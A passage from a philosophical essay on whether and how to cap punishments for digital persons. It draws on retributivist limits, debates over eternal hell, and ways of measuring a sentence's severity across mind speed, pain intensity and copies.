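Cardinal proportionality may also have no content at all. Berman (2020) observes that philosophers agree on proportionality only superficially, and that they dispute, among other things, whether the principle can support absolute judgments or only comparative ones. If it is only comparative, a retributivist has no objection to the severe scale as such. Most people object to 40 years for littering, which counts against this view, but their objection doesn't show where the top of the scale should be.

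### An eye for an eye

The oldest retributive limit on punishment is lex talionis, the law of retaliation, which requires the punishment to match the crime. Its original purpose was to stop people from taking more than an eye for an eye, despite its reputation for barbarity. Kant, its most famous philosophical defender, also treated it as a limit. He wrote that a criminal can complain of injustice unless he suffers what he inflicted on others, at least in spirit. By that standard, a murderer sentenced to 1,000 years of pain could complain of injustice.

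The principle of "an eye for an eye" is hard to apply literally to a digital person, who has no eyes. Waldron's *Lex Talionis* gives a more flexible reading, on which the punishment should share some or all of the features that made the crime wrong. It can't match the crime in every respect, since it happens at another time and to another person. A murder was wrong perhaps because it ended a life or, more abstractly, because it violently disrupted the life that somebody was directing for himself. Details such as the day of the week or the age of the weapon don't matter. On the more abstract description, a long imprisonment might be a fitting response to murder because it also disrupts a life.

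This reading counts against the sentence in the murder case. If the victim died quickly, pain was not part of what made the killing wrong, so the principle gives no reason to inflict it. Kant would also have rejected the sentence, but for a different reason. He thought that even the most miserable life was different in kind from death, and that only death was a fitting punishment for murder. For a digital person, that would presumably mean deletion.

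The principle is much less reassuring when the offender is a torturer. Suppose he tortured 300 people for a month each. A strict match would be 25 years of torture. If he had instead run a simulated hell for a million people, each for 1,000 subjective years, lex talionis would require a billion years in a similar hell. The encyclopedia's supplement describes repeated torture as too extreme even for someone who has committed many such acts, and most contemporary retributivists do not measure proportionality by lex talionis.

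Waldron's version can avoid the billion years. He thinks the best reason for the principle is that it makes an offender experience his kind of act from another point of view, which doesn't obviously require a repetition for each victim. But then the torturer of one person and the torturer of a million might get the same punishment. Waldron contrasts his approach with a formula of Nozick's, on which the punishment deserved is

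r × H,

where H is the magnitude of the wrong and r, between 0 and 1, is the offender's degree of responsibility. Lex talionis as he understands it concerns similarity, not amount. It doesn't presuppose any scale of severity, and he counts this as an advantage because such scales always seem artificial to him. So his reading can help a community choose the kind of punishment, but it can't fix the top of a scale. Nozick's formula can't do so either, since it doesn't tell us how many years correspond to a given H.

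### Who decides what is "not undeserved"?

Norval Morris, an influential writer on sentencing, held that desert sets a range of acceptable sentences rather than a single correct one. Under his "limiting retributivism", desert rules out sentences that are clearly too severe, and occasionally ones that are too lenient. The sentences that remain are "not undeserved". Other aims, such as deterrence, equality and parsimony, determine the sentence within that range, as Frase explains in *Sentencing Principles in Theory and Practice* (1997). In *Limiting Retributivism* (2003), Frase argues that this is already the consensus model, and finds some version of it in almost every American state and in many other countries.

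The American record suggests that the range does little to restrain punishment. McLeod (2024), in *Preventing Undeserved Punishment*, describes how the norm against undeserved punishment coexists in the United States with mass incarceration and many sentences that seem far harsher than the offender deserved. Critics there increasingly blame the idea of desert itself, which they consider too malleable to limit anything. Legislators may have ignored the norm, or they may have sincerely believed that their long sentences were deserved.

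How strict the limit is depends on who sets the range. If a community's own judges set it, they will base it on the moral views around them, so a community founded by people who want a hell will have a very high upper limit. Experts could not easily correct them. Kolber thinks that nobody has convincingly explained how to tell which punishments are proportional to which crimes. Husak, who writes on how to measure the severity of punishment, explicitly leaves aside how to anchor the scale and what part social conventions play in anchoring it.

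The framework keeper could set one range for everybody, perhaps based on the views of all the communities together. This would restrain the harsh community, but the limit would no longer come from its own idea of desert, and the community would want a reason to accept it.

### Respect for the offender's humanity

Kant set another limit, which doesn't depend on any calculation. He insisted that a murderer must die, but without any maltreatment that would make the humanity in the person suffering it abominable. Even a murderer who tortured his victims must not be tortured in return. By "humanity" Kant mainly meant the capacity to reason and to choose one's own goals. Any digital person who can be held responsible has that capacity, so the limit should protect even those who were never human.

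This limit may exist to protect the condemned person, who keeps a claim to respect whatever he has done. Waldron thinks it protects the punishers, whose own moral character would suffer if they tortured anyone. He has the same worry about officials who administer floggings and a public that enjoys executions.

The difference matters for digital punishment because a program could carry out the sentence with no guard present, so no official would be corrupted by inflicting it. The judges and the public would still know what they had ordered, but that is a weaker safeguard if the sentence runs in a sealed computer and nobody thinks about it again. A claim that belongs to the offender would still hold if punishment were automated, so it seems the better basis for a cap.

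Murphy, in *Retribution*, goes further and grounds desert in human dignity. He thinks that retribution, properly understood, is the best corrective to excessive punishment. Other retributivists can treat dignity as a separate principle that forbids some punishments even when the offender deserves them. Dignity limits what the court may do on either view, but a community that accepts desert without dignity will see no inconsistency in ignoring that limit.

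Respect for humanity can't rule out much besides torture if it allows the punishments Kant endorsed. He recommended castration for rapists, and he thought that a thief, having made everyone's property insecure, should own nothing and work for the state as a slave, possibly for life. The principle also restricts how a prisoner is treated more than how long the sentence lasts. Ten thousand years in a clean cell with books and visitors would not obviously violate it.

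### The murder case

The sentence in the murder case is far too severe by any scale now in use, and both positive and negative retributivists would condemn it. If a community has adopted a severe scale, the pain is the part of the sentence most open to objection. Kant's limit forbids it, and lex talionis supports it only if the murderer tortured his victim.

Many retributivists also deny that suffering is what wrongdoers deserve. Some think wrongdoers deserve to lose their liberty or to feel guilty. The British philosopher Antony Duff thinks punishment should communicate censure and help the offender to repent. On these views, an offender has to understand his punishment as a response to what he did. After a century of unbroken pain he might not be able to, and the remaining 900 years would then be mere suffering. The community might reply that it could keep his mind clear, but then he would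 have understood the message long before the end.

Wrongful convictions are another problem. Waldron wants punishments to leave some chance of redress for people who turn out to be innocent. This sentence would be over before anyone could hear an appeal.

The strongest retributivist argument against the sentence starts from uncertainty about what the crime deserves. Suppose a court is 90% sure that a murder deserves 1,000 years, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it deserves only 30. If it imposes the longer sentence, it accepts a 10% chance of inflicting 970 undeserved years. Retributivists generally think it worse to punish the undeserving than to let the guilty off, which is why they demand proof beyond reasonable doubt. They should therefore choose from the lower end of the range they find plausible, and a court that did otherwise would be over-punishing recklessly. Because the argument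 depends on doubt, it won't persuade a fanatic who is certain that the severe scale is right.

A defender of the severe scale could still fairly argue that a maximum of 20 years suits creatures who live for about 80, and that no theory of desert produced the figure. She could add that a longer scale gives more room to distinguish offenders. If the sentence for one murder is 20 years and no sentence can exceed 40, someone who murders a thousand people can get only twice as much as someone who murders one. But this second point is a reason to reserve the longest sentences for mass murderers, and the offender in the murder case killed one person.

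Her best argument is that in a society where nobody ages, a murder might take away thousands of years of life, so a sentence of 1,000 years could be shorter than what the victim lost. But by the same reasoning, the murder of a 90-year-old human would deserve only a few years in prison, and few people believe that. Even if the argument succeeds, it supports taking 1,000 years of freedom from the murderer, not inflicting 1,000 years of pain. Neither Kant's limit nor the ordinal rules could clearly exclude a 1,000-year sentence without the pain.

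## Can a finite wrong deserve punishment without end?

The sentence in the murder case ends after 1,000 years, but the apostasy sentence never ends. Theologians and philosophers have argued for centuries about whether God could justly punish anyone forever, and much of what they say also applies to a hell that people might build.

### The traditional doctrine

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heaven and Hell*, by the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig, divides the traditional Christian doctrine into four theses:

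1. The purpose of hell is to punish people whose earthly lives warrant it.
2. Nobody who goes there can possibly get out.
3. Some people will go there.
4. Hell is a place of unending conscious existence.

Builders of a simulated hell could copy most of this. The second thesis would be the hardest to copy, because whoever runs the computer can switch it off.

An endless hell is hard to justify except by desert. *The Evolution of Retribution* finds that none of the usual benefits of punishment requires it to be endless. The damned will never return to society as better people, and a very long finite sentence, such as two million years, would presumably deter almost any crime. Buckareff and Plug, in *Hell and the Problem of Evil*, add that the living can't see the damned suffer, so only the threat of hell can deter them. A community could let people watch its simulated hell, and then the suffering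 itself might deter them. But it is hard to believe that eternity would deter anyone who wasn't already deterred by two million years.

*The Evolution of Retribution* also questions the intuition that deserved suffering is good in itself. Evolution probably favoured a taste for revenge because revenge deterred attacks, so that taste is poor evidence that punishment has any value apart from its effects. If this argument is right, it undermines the retributive case for a ten-year sentence as much as for an endless one. A retributivist who opposes only endless punishment therefore needs a different argument.

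### The infinity argument

The usual argument applies proportionality to hell:

1. A finite person can do only a finite amount of wrong.
2. A finite amount of wrong deserves at most a finite amount of suffering.
3. Punishment without end inflicts an infinite amount of suffering.
4. Therefore no finite person deserves punishment without end.

The philosopher Stephen Kershnar, whose version of the argument Buckareff and Plug set out, defends the first premise by asking how anyone could do infinite harm. He thinks the only way to do it to an ordinary person is to get them sent to hell. If hell existed only to punish people for that, it would be better to have no hell. By this reasoning, the people who came closest to doing infinite harm in the apostasy case would be the ones running the hell.

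The third premise is false as it stands. Take a year of pain at its starting level as the unit. If the pain never changes, the total after *n* years is *n*, which grows without limit. If the pain halves each year, the total is

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹.

This approaches 2 but never passes it. The prisoner suffers for ever, yet all the suffering adds up to two years at the first year's level. But fading pain doesn't always have a finite total. If the pain in year *n* is 1/*n* of the pain in the first year, the total eventually passes any number, though it takes more than 12,000 years to reach 10.

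| Total after | Constant pain | Pain that halves each year | Pain of 1/*n* in year *n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 years | 10 | 1.998 | 2.93 |
| 100 years | 100 | just under 2 | 5.19 |
| 1,000 years | 1,000 | just under 2 | 7.49 |
| Limit | none | 2 | none |

In traditional pictures of hell, the pain does not fade. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hell* cites Augustine's view that the fire burns the damned without consuming their flesh, and a verse of the Qur'an (4:56) in which God replaces their skin whenever it burns away. A programmer could do much the same by resetting a prisoner's tolerance of pain. The infinity argument therefore applies to any hell, including these, in which the suffering never falls below some fixed level. It may even apply to the halving hell. By the thirty-first year the pain would be about a billionth of what it was at first, but the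 prisoner would still be locked up. If each year of confinement is a harm of its own, the total harm again has no limit.

Anyone setting a cap must therefore specify whether it limits duration, total suffering or both. If it limited only duration, a court could make the permitted years as painful as it liked, while a limit only on total suffering, measured as pain, would let a court hold someone for ever as long as the pain faded quickly enough.

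### Offences against God

The most famous reply denies the first premise. Anselm, an eleventh-century archbishop of Canterbury, thought no punishment too great for someone who offends God. Thomas Aquinas considered the argument that since it is worse to kill a prince than a private citizen, and God is infinitely greater than either, a sin against God deserves infinite punishment. He accepted this argument for sin insofar as it is a turning away from God. Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century American theologian, argued that our duty to love and obey someone grows with their worth, so failing in our duty to God is infinitely bad.

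This requires every sin to be a sin against God, even an atheist's theft of a wallet. Defenders have a fairly good answer, which is that someone who hurts an infant also wrongs its mother, even if he doesn't know she exists, and that everything depends on God more completely than an infant depends on its mother.

The claim about status is weaker. Killing a human being is worse than killing a dog, but, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, killing a saint's best friend seems no worse than killing a criminal's. Kershnar objects that the God of classical theism can't be harmed, though a defender could reply that we can wrong someone without harming them. Kvanvig's objection is harder to answer. Even if every sin is infinitely bad, the punishment it deserves also depends on what the sinner knew and intended. Causing a death, for example, is among the worst things a person can do,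 yet someone who does it by accident may deserve no punishment.

In *Hell and the God of Justice* (1975), the American philosopher Marilyn McCord Adams questioned whether justice would require God to damn any sinners, even if they deserved it. Justice would require this only if a just person may never treat anyone better than they deserve. Christians can't easily accept that rule, because they believe that God forgives sinners. Anselm himself thought that Christ's suffering made this forgiveness possible.

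Adams also considered whether a finite person could do infinite wrong just by wanting to. She imagined a man, Brown, who wants to torture Black for ever, tortures him for 30 years, and is disappointed when Black dies. Brown is very wicked, but she thought torturing Black for ever would reflect even worse on him, because he would have to keep wanting it for ever. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that wishing for infinite harm is as bad as doing it. In any case, the claim would apply to few apostates, since few of them want to torture anybody.

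### Sinning in hell

Charles Seymour, a philosopher of religion, defends endless punishment without claiming that any single sin deserves it. On his view, the damned go on sinning in hell, and each new sin earns a further finite punishment. Kershnar finds this kind of justification circular, because hell would then exist to punish people for what they do in hell. Buckareff and Plug note that Seymour's view also changes the doctrine, since nobody's original sentence would be endless.

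Whether such a hell ever ends depends on how quickly its inmates reoffend. Suppose that the original sentence is *T* years and that each year served leads on average to *k* further years of punishment. If *k* is less than 1, the total is

*T* + *Tk* + *Tk*² + … = *T* / (1 − *k*).

For an original sentence of 30 years, the total is 60 years if *k* is 0.5 and 300 years if *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, the punishment never ends.

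The people who run a simulated hell largely control *k*. They decide which acts count as offences and how many years each one adds. They also decide how much pain the inmates are in, and almost anyone would eventually curse a torturer. A theologian can reply that God leaves every sinner a real chance to stop. A human jailer could claim the same, but he would have a motive to lie, and a curse forced out by pain deserves little or no punishment anyway.

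### Hell as a choice

Many recent writers have given up the idea that hell is a punishment. They think God wants everyone in heaven but will not force anyone to stay with him, and that hell is separation from God for those who reject him. On this view, the damned suffer because of their own bad character, and in one version they could leave at any time but never want to.

This may be the most humane defence of hell, but it hardly helps to justify building a simulated one. If a community honours an apostate's choice to leave its religion, he would naturally live somewhere else, and nobody needs to hurt him. The community could say that he knew the penalty when he renounced the faith. But in a later paper, which Buckareff and Plug discuss, Adams argued that people can't adequately conceive of suffering beyond anything they could experience, so they are less responsible for bringing it on themselves.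 Even if the community let new members try its hell for an hour, they would learn very little about what an eternity there would be like.

### Lewis's accusation and Sider's borderline cases

The American philosopher David Lewis turned the infinity argument against believers. In *Divine evil* (2007), published after his death, he argued that the torments of hell would be infinitely worse than all the suffering and sin in history. He thought it immoral to worship a God who inflicted them. A simulated hell could exceed the suffering in history without being infinite. Perhaps a hundred billion people have ever lived. At a generous average of 40 years each, human history contains four trillion years of life. A million apostates running at a million times normal speed would live through that much in four years of clock time.

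*The Justice and Goodness of Hell* (2011), which defends the traditional doctrine with arguments from Aquinas, distinguishes two objections in Lewis. Lewis might mean that the punishment is unjust, or that God does something dreadful by creating people who can justly incur it. A community with a simulated hell would have to answer both. The second would apply to members who had children or made new digital persons under its penal code. Kenneth Himma has argued that people who believe in hell should not have children, even if they feel sure of their own salvation, because they can't guarantee that their children will avoid it.

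Sider (2002), in *Hell and Vagueness*, asks where God draws the line between heaven and hell, rather than how bad sins are. He assumes that everyone goes to one or the other, and that hell is much worse. Suppose that God judged people by how many obscenities they had uttered. Then, for some number *N*, someone who had uttered *N* obscenities would go to hell and someone who had uttered *N* − 1 would go to heaven, although justice forbids treating people who are almost exactly alike so differently. Faith would be no better a criterion, because it has borderline cases, such as the drunkard who sincerely repents every Sunday and relapses every Monday.

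Almeida (2008), in *On Vague Eschatology*, replies that two people might be almost alike even though only one is beyond redemption, which would justify treating them differently. This seems to leave the same problem, since somebody must still be the first person beyond redemption.

Universities also draw arbitrary lines when they admit students, and Sider excuses them because they have few places and incomplete information. The judges of apostates could make a similar excuse, but they could instead make the penalty depend on how far the person has departed from the faith. Someone who skips prayers and someone who denounces the faith in public would then get different penalties, and a borderline apostate would get hardly any. An endless hell for all apostates rules out such differences, and uncertainty about who has really renounced the faith is a reason to avoid it.

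### Hells that end

Some Christians accept the infinity argument and revise the doctrine of hell. Annihilationists believe that the damned eventually cease to exist, perhaps after a period of suffering that atones for their sins. For a digital person, this would mean a finite sentence followed by deletion. Kvanvig doubts that annihilation is milder than endless hell, because people usually regard execution as worse than life imprisonment. But that comparison depends on what the imprisonment is like, and many people would surely choose deletion over endless torment. Universalists believe that everyone will eventually reach heaven, and most of them allow for a temporary hell first.

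Muslim scholars have also debated how long hell lasts. The Qur'an describes unbelievers remaining there for ever, and most Sunni theologians have held that sinful Muslims will eventually leave but unbelievers will not. The Mu'tazilites, an early rationalist school, thought that a Muslim who died without repenting of a grave sin would never leave. In the fourteenth century, Ibn Taymiyya and his student Ibn Qayyim al-Jawziyya argued that hell itself would end. They cited Qur'an 11:107, which describes the damned staying there as long as the heavens and the earth last, unless God wills otherwise. Ibn al-Qayyim reasoned that hell exists to purify people, so it would have no purpose once they were pure. Their contemporary Taqi al-Din al-Subki replied that Muslims had always agreed that hell was eternal.

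The mystic Ibn Arabi, who died in 1240, took a position between these. He thought that some people would stay in the Fire for ever but would eventually stop suffering there and even find it pleasant. Their total suffering would therefore be limited, much as it is in the hell where pain halves every year.

A religious community that wanted to soften its penalties would therefore find support from respected authorities in its own tradition. In the majority Sunni view, unbelievers, including apostates, are never released from the Fire, but that view concerns God's judgment, not a human court's.

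### When the judge is not God

Most defences of an endless hell depend on facts about God, and they fail when a human court or an AI takes his place. A court can't claim infinite status for itself. It could claim to punish an apostate on God's behalf for wronging God, but most believers reserve that judgment to God, who may prefer to forgive. A superintelligent judge would also have only finite status, though it might be as far above its subjects as they are above dogs. By the reasoning that wronging a prince is worse than wronging a citizen, it could claim that offences against it were especially serious, which is a good reason to distrust that reasoning.

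Human judges also make mistakes. Suppose there is one chance in a million that a prisoner doesn't deserve his sentence. After a million years of constant pain, the expected amount of undeserved pain is one year, and after a billion years it is a thousand. This amount grows without limit however small the chance of error, so the earlier argument from uncertainty about desert is strongest against endless punishment. An AI that could inspect a digital mind in detail might make fewer factual mistakes, but it could still be wrong about what punishment, if any, apostasy deserves.

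Seymour's defence and the choice view depend less on who the judge is, but neither would justify the punishment in the apostasy case. Seymour's defence allows only a finite sentence for the original offence, though the jailers could extend it for as long as they kept provoking new offences. The choice view supports separating the person from the community but not punishing them.

The infinity argument is seriously limited because it applies only to endless punishment. A community could concede every point against endless punishment and instead sentence its apostates to two million years, which might still be wildly disproportionate.

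## How severe is a punishment that can be sped up, intensified and copied?

A sentence of two million years is finite, so anyone who objects to it must show that it is too severe, which requires a way to measure severity. Courts today mostly count years. This works tolerably well for humans because their minds all run at about the same speed and each person can be in only one place at a time.

### Does severity depend on what the prisoner feels?

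Legal theorists disagree about what the length of a prison sentence is supposed to measure. Kolber (2009), in *The Subjective Experience of Punishment*, imagines two offenders, Sensitive and Insensitive, who commit the same crime and serve four years in identical prisons. Sensitive lives in constant fear and distress, while Insensitive finds prison merely difficult and unpleasant. Kolber thinks Sensitive receives the harsher punishment.

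Kolber's main reason is that nobody should knowingly cause another person serious distress without a justification. Suppose a sadistic warden puts something in the prison's water that makes the inmates more anxious. Their cells and sentences stay the same, so a theorist who ignored experience would have no grounds for objecting. Kolber thinks most people would also object if a pollutant got into the water by accident and the warden knew but didn't bother to close a valve.

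Kolber also argues that physical measures of severity are only rough proxies. If a community punished people with electric shocks, and the same voltage hurt a 100-pound person far more than a 300-pound person, it would have to use different voltages to punish them equally. A smaller cell is worse than a larger one mainly because people dislike being cramped. Kolber doubts that a man has undergone any retributive punishment if guards barricade his house for a week but he happens to stay in and never finds out.

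Gray (2010), in *Punishment as Suffering*, defends the opposite view, objectivism. On this view, we should describe and justify punishment without reference to what particular offenders feel, because suffering is only a possible effect of punishment, neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Gray argues against Kolber that if severity depended on suffering, courts would have to give lighter sentences to rich and sensitive offenders than to those toughened by poverty. Gray finds this absurd and therefore rejects the premise that punishment is suffering. Kolber doesn't recommend shorter prison terms for sensitive offenders, and he allows that there may be good policy reasons for equal terms, but he insists that equal terms are not equal punishments.

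In *Bentham on Stilts*, Markel and Flanders (2010) accept that people react differently to the same punishment. They deny that this variation is critically relevant to how a liberal democracy should design and justify retributive punishment. They may be right about liberal democracies, but a cap would mainly restrain other kinds of communities.

In the murder case, Kolber and an objectivist would measure some of the same things. Kolber would compare how each instance feels during the sentence with how it would have felt otherwise. An objectivist would look at what the court imposed, which here is the pain itself rather than something with pain as a side effect. They would still disagree about an instance that happened to feel more pain than the court had ordered.

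Subjectivists and objectivists would differ more over a thousand years of simulated imprisonment without deliberate pain. An objectivist who measures lost liberty must decide whether to count what the prisoner misses outside or the time he spends confined. A human who serves thirty years misses his children's childhood. A digital person who served 1,000 years between breakfast and dinner would miss almost nothing in the outside world, but he would have spent all that time unable to choose his company or his work.

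For the purpose of setting a cap, Kolber has the better case, even if objectivists are right about what courts should aim at. He and his critics discuss differences that prisoners already have, but a court could create such differences in digital persons. If a cap allowed twenty years in a standard cell, a jailer could comply with it and still raise the prisoner's sensitivity until the cell became unbearable, much as the warden did with the water. An objectivist could forbid the tampering as an extra imposition, but the reason for forbidding it would be that it makes the prisoner feel worse. Kolber similarly argues that even retributivists who treat proportionality only as an upper limit must consider experience when they set that limit.

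### A formula for total suffering

A simple measure multiplies how bad the suffering is by how long it lasts, and then adds up the results for all instances:

*S* = *I*₁*T*₁ + *I*₂*T*₂ + … + *I*ₙ*T*ₙ

If *n* instances receive the same treatment, each for a subjective time *T* and with suffering of average intensity *I*, their total suffering is *n* × *I* × *T*. This measures only part of the punishment's severity because it leaves out disgrace and lost liberty.

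In the murder case, let the intensity of the pain that the court ordered be 1. Each of the 100 instances serves 1,000 subjective years, so the total is

100 × 1 × 1,000 = 100,000 person-years of pain.

Since the computers finish within a day, a framework keeper who limited sentences by the clock would permit this one, as the following figures show:

| Speed-up | Clock time for 1,000 subjective years | Subjective years possible in 20 years of clock time |
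|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 years | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1 year | 20,000 |
| 1 million | 8.8 hours | 20 million |
| 1 billion | 32 seconds | 20 billion |

No single clock limit suits minds that run at very different speeds. With a limit of 20 years by the clock, the court could run the whole sentence 20,000 times. The limit would have to be ten and a half minutes to hold a prisoner running a million times faster than normal to 20 subjective years. But then a prisoner running at human speed could serve no more than ten and a half minutes for murder.

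### Speed

The formula uses subjective time because that seems to be what matters to the person in pain. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, apply this principle to benefits, citing a 2014 paper by Bostrom and Yudkowsky. If a digital mind experiences thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, they think subjective time is the correct measure of how much well-being it gains from a longer life. It would be strange to measure a prisoner's suffering differently.

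They expect digital minds to run at least thousands of times faster than humans, and perhaps millions, because computer components switch millions of times faster than neurons fire. But speed alone might not make long sentences cheap. They cite an estimate that doubling a mind's speed would at first require nearly twice the hardware, so a subjective year would cost about the same at either speed. Near the limits of technology, each further increase in speed would cost more. A court that only wanted to save money could run the sentence slowly on one modest computer. Speed would mainly let the sentence finish before anyone could intervene.

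Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *Welfare and felt duration* (2023) that a pain is not worse for you just because it feels longer, if its intensity and clock duration stay the same. He begins by separating how long a pain feels from how long you believe it lasts. Someone in pain for six minutes who believes throughout that it is only five is no better off for the mistake. So if subjective duration matters, it must be because of how the time feels.

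But it is unclear how time feels to a fast mind. Time seems to drag when people are frightened or in pain. A digital person who had always run a million times faster than a human would presumably not feel this, because its own speed would seem normal. Mogensen thinks we should instead find out which psychological variables make time seem slow to humans, and ask whether those variables normally have different values in other minds. For example, some minds may have more moments of experience per second. A flickering light looks continuous to a human at about 60 flashes a second, but the pied flycatcher, a small bird, can see the gaps until the rate reaches 146. Mogensen concludes that more felt duration does not by itself make a pain worse on either of the two recent accounts of felt duration he finds most attractive.

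If clock time were the right measure, the murder sentence would amount to about 877 hours of pain, or five weeks, spread over 100 instances. Mogensen thinks this measure is much more plausible than it first appears, but he also takes seriously the idea that neither kind of duration matters fundamentally.

If the court ran the same sentence at half the speed, the clock measure would imply that the prisoner suffered twice as much. This is hard to accept, because every thought, memory and scream would be the same and he could not detect any difference. Bostrom and Shulman hold that the amount of experience would be the same too. Mogensen acknowledges that thought experiments about digital reproductions of an experience persuade many people, though he believes he can answer them.

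Even a small chance that subjective time matters would be enough to condemn the murder sentence. Someone who was 90% sure that only clock time matters would still have to accept a 10% chance that each instance suffers for 1,000 years, or an expected 100 years. A cautious keeper could limit both subjective and clock time. The clock limit would protect a prisoner whom a court ran so slowly that one subjective year of pain took a thousand years outside.

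### Intensity

Human pain has an upper limit set by the human nervous system. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution adjusted the strength of pain and pleasure to make animals act in ways that helped them reproduce. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having more offspring, whereas no single meal improves those chances nearly as much, which may be why the worst pains are more intense than the best pleasures. This explanation doesn't imply that the worst human pain is the worst possible. Shulman and Bostrom consider it possible, though more speculative, that engineers could create misery entirely outside human experience. They argue that even if a pain that takes over the whole mind is already as intense as any pain can be, a larger mind might contain a greater amount of it.

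A jailer could also increase suffering without raising the peak, by stopping the prisoner from getting used to it. The legal scholars John Bronsteen, Christopher Buccafusco and Jonathan Masur, whom Gray criticises, stress that people adapt well to many features of prison life. Shulman and Bostrom point out that boredom and tolerance wear down human pleasures, and that designers could loosen these mechanisms in digital minds. A designer could presumably do the same to whatever wears down distress. Suppose that a prisoner's distress would normally fall to a tenth of its first level after a year. Over 1,000 years, his total would be

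1 + (999 × 0.1) = 100.9.

If the jailer blocked adaptation, the total would be 1,000. The cell and the length of the sentence would be the same, but the prisoner would suffer almost ten times as much.

All these figures depend on a unit of intensity, and nobody has one that works for every mind. Like the voltage in Kolber's example, the same setting on a pain program might hurt two differently built minds to very different degrees. Kolber notes that courts already estimate pain and emotional distress in injury cases, but those judges and juries are estimating the pain of other humans.

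Preferences don't give us a common unit either. Economists represent a person's preferences with a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that the person's choices, including choices between gambles, maximise the expected number. If *u* is such a function, so is *au* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*. We can therefore multiply all of someone's numbers by a thousand without changing any of their choices, so we can't tell from the numbers alone whether one person minds something a thousand times as much as another does. Shulman and Bostrom discuss methods that put different agents on a common scale by giving each an equal say, but object that such a method might give a digital thermostat as much weight as a complex mind.

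Comparisons within one mind are easier. If a prisoner would accept 100 days in a plain cell to avoid one day of a certain pain, the pain is about 100 times as bad by his own standards. The keeper could use such trade-offs to limit intensity if nobody had edited the prisoner's preferences first. But these trade-offs would not settle how his plain day compares with another mind's. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists as a further open question whether two pains of the same intensity can differ in how conscious they are.

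### Copies

A hundred instances with different experiences undergo a hundred separate punishments. It is less clear how many punishments there are if their experiences are identical. Suppose the court starts all 100 instances from the same state, runs them on computers without randomness, and gives them exactly the same sensations. They will then have the same thoughts at the same time for the whole 1,000 years.

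Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in identical states have two experiences (Duplication) or only one (Unification). He separates this question from how many persons there are, since one person might have two identical experiences at once.

Bostrom's first argument for Duplication is moral. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so suffering would be no reason to avoid making the copy. He also finds it far-fetched that torture could become less wrong because an exact copy of the victim's brain state happened to exist elsewhere.

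He adds that the universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible human brain state almost certainly occurs somewhere. Unification would then imply that nobody could ever cause a new pain. This argument is less decisive than it looks, because even under Duplication, adding one pain to an infinite number doesn't make the number larger. But Duplication does at least imply that the torturer has caused a pain that would not otherwise have existed.

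Bostrom also argues that Unification would undermine science. In an infinite universe, some observers mistakenly measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 3.1 kelvin when it is 2.7. We trust our reading because such mistakes are rare. If identical experiences counted only once, correct readings would no longer outnumber mistaken ones, and our reading would no longer be good evidence.

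The only explicit defender of Unification Bostrom could find was the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, with surgeons swapping one small part after another until all the matter had changed places. You never seem to move, yet you end up at the other end of the table, so Zuboff concluded that you must have been at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about persons, and that at every stage there are two lumps of brain matter, each producing an experience.

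The murder case gives another reason to doubt Unification. If it were true, 100 instances with identical experiences would suffer only 1,000 years in total. If each instance then heard a slightly different noise, their experiences would diverge and the total would begin to grow a hundred times as fast. It is hard to believe that a court could avoid 99% of the suffering by making sure every instance heard the same noise.

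It can be hard to tell how many copies of a digital prisoner exist. Engineers often run the same calculation on spare components in case one fails, and this need not create another mind. Bostrom imagines splitting every wire in a computer lengthwise and sliding a thin sheet of insulation between the halves. Before the insulation goes in, there is one computer with thick wires. Once it is complete, there are two, because each half could respond to different inputs without affecting the other. If the insulation sometimes lets signals through, he argues, there can be a fractional number of experiences. An inspector counting the prisoners in a data centre would therefore have to find out which circuits could run independently, not just count the processors.

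### Why one total is not enough

Very different sentences can have the same total. Each of these adds up to 1,000 person-years of pain at the intensity in the murder case:

| Instances | Subjective time for each | Intensity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 years | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 years | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 10 years | 100 | 1,000 |
| 365,250 | 1 day | 1 | 1,000 |

Someone who cares only about the amount of suffering should consider these sentences equally bad, though many people would not. Nobody in the first row suffers for more than ten years, and anyone facing one of these sentences would much rather be one of the hundred than the single prisoner in the second row. But the first sentence makes 99 more minds suffer, which is a serious objection if the copies don't deserve punishment.

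A defender of the total could answer that the thousand-year prisoner probably suffers more in an average year, because he despairs or forgets that he ever had another life. His intensity would then be higher than 1, and the totals would not be equal. To test this answer, suppose that the jailer resets the prisoner's memory every ten years, so that he goes through the same decade 100 times without knowing it. His total now equals that of the hundred instances. If his sentence then seems no worse than theirs, what troubled us was how the long punishment builds up in one continuous mind. If it still seems worse, the reason must be that it all happens to the same person. A single total can't represent either concern.

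Retributivists also need to know how much punishment each offender receives, not just the total, because proportionality limits what each may get.

### A cap on the total or a limit on each factor

A cap of 1,000 person-years would permit every sentence in the table. Suppose that the keeper instead allowed one instance, 20 subjective years, and an intensity no higher than 1. Those limits would rule out all four, and they would also keep the total to 20 person-years, since

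*n* × *I* × *T* ≤ 1 × 1 × 20.

Limits on all three factors always imply a limit on the total, but a limit on the total doesn't restrict any one factor.

Separate limits would also be less sensitive to mistakes about intensity. Under a single limit on the total, if the keeper underestimated a pain by a factor of ten, a court could impose ten times the permitted amount without anyone noticing. With separate limits, the pain would still be too intense, but only one copy of the prisoner would feel it, and that copy would be released after 20 years.

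Separate limits are less flexible than a cap on the total. A prisoner might prefer 25 years in a comfortable simulated town to 20 years in a harsh prison, but a limit of 20 years would forbid the sentence he considers milder. A cap on the total would allow it. The keeper could permit some exceptions to separate limits, though a community could abuse them by pressuring its prisoners to agree.

Courts could also try to evade a limit on time by resetting a prisoner's memory and starting the sentence again. Mogensen describes a mind that can't remember anything from even a second ago. Two minutes of pain are surely worse for that mind than one, even though it can't tell the difference. The limit should therefore count every year the prisoner has served, whether or not he remembers it.

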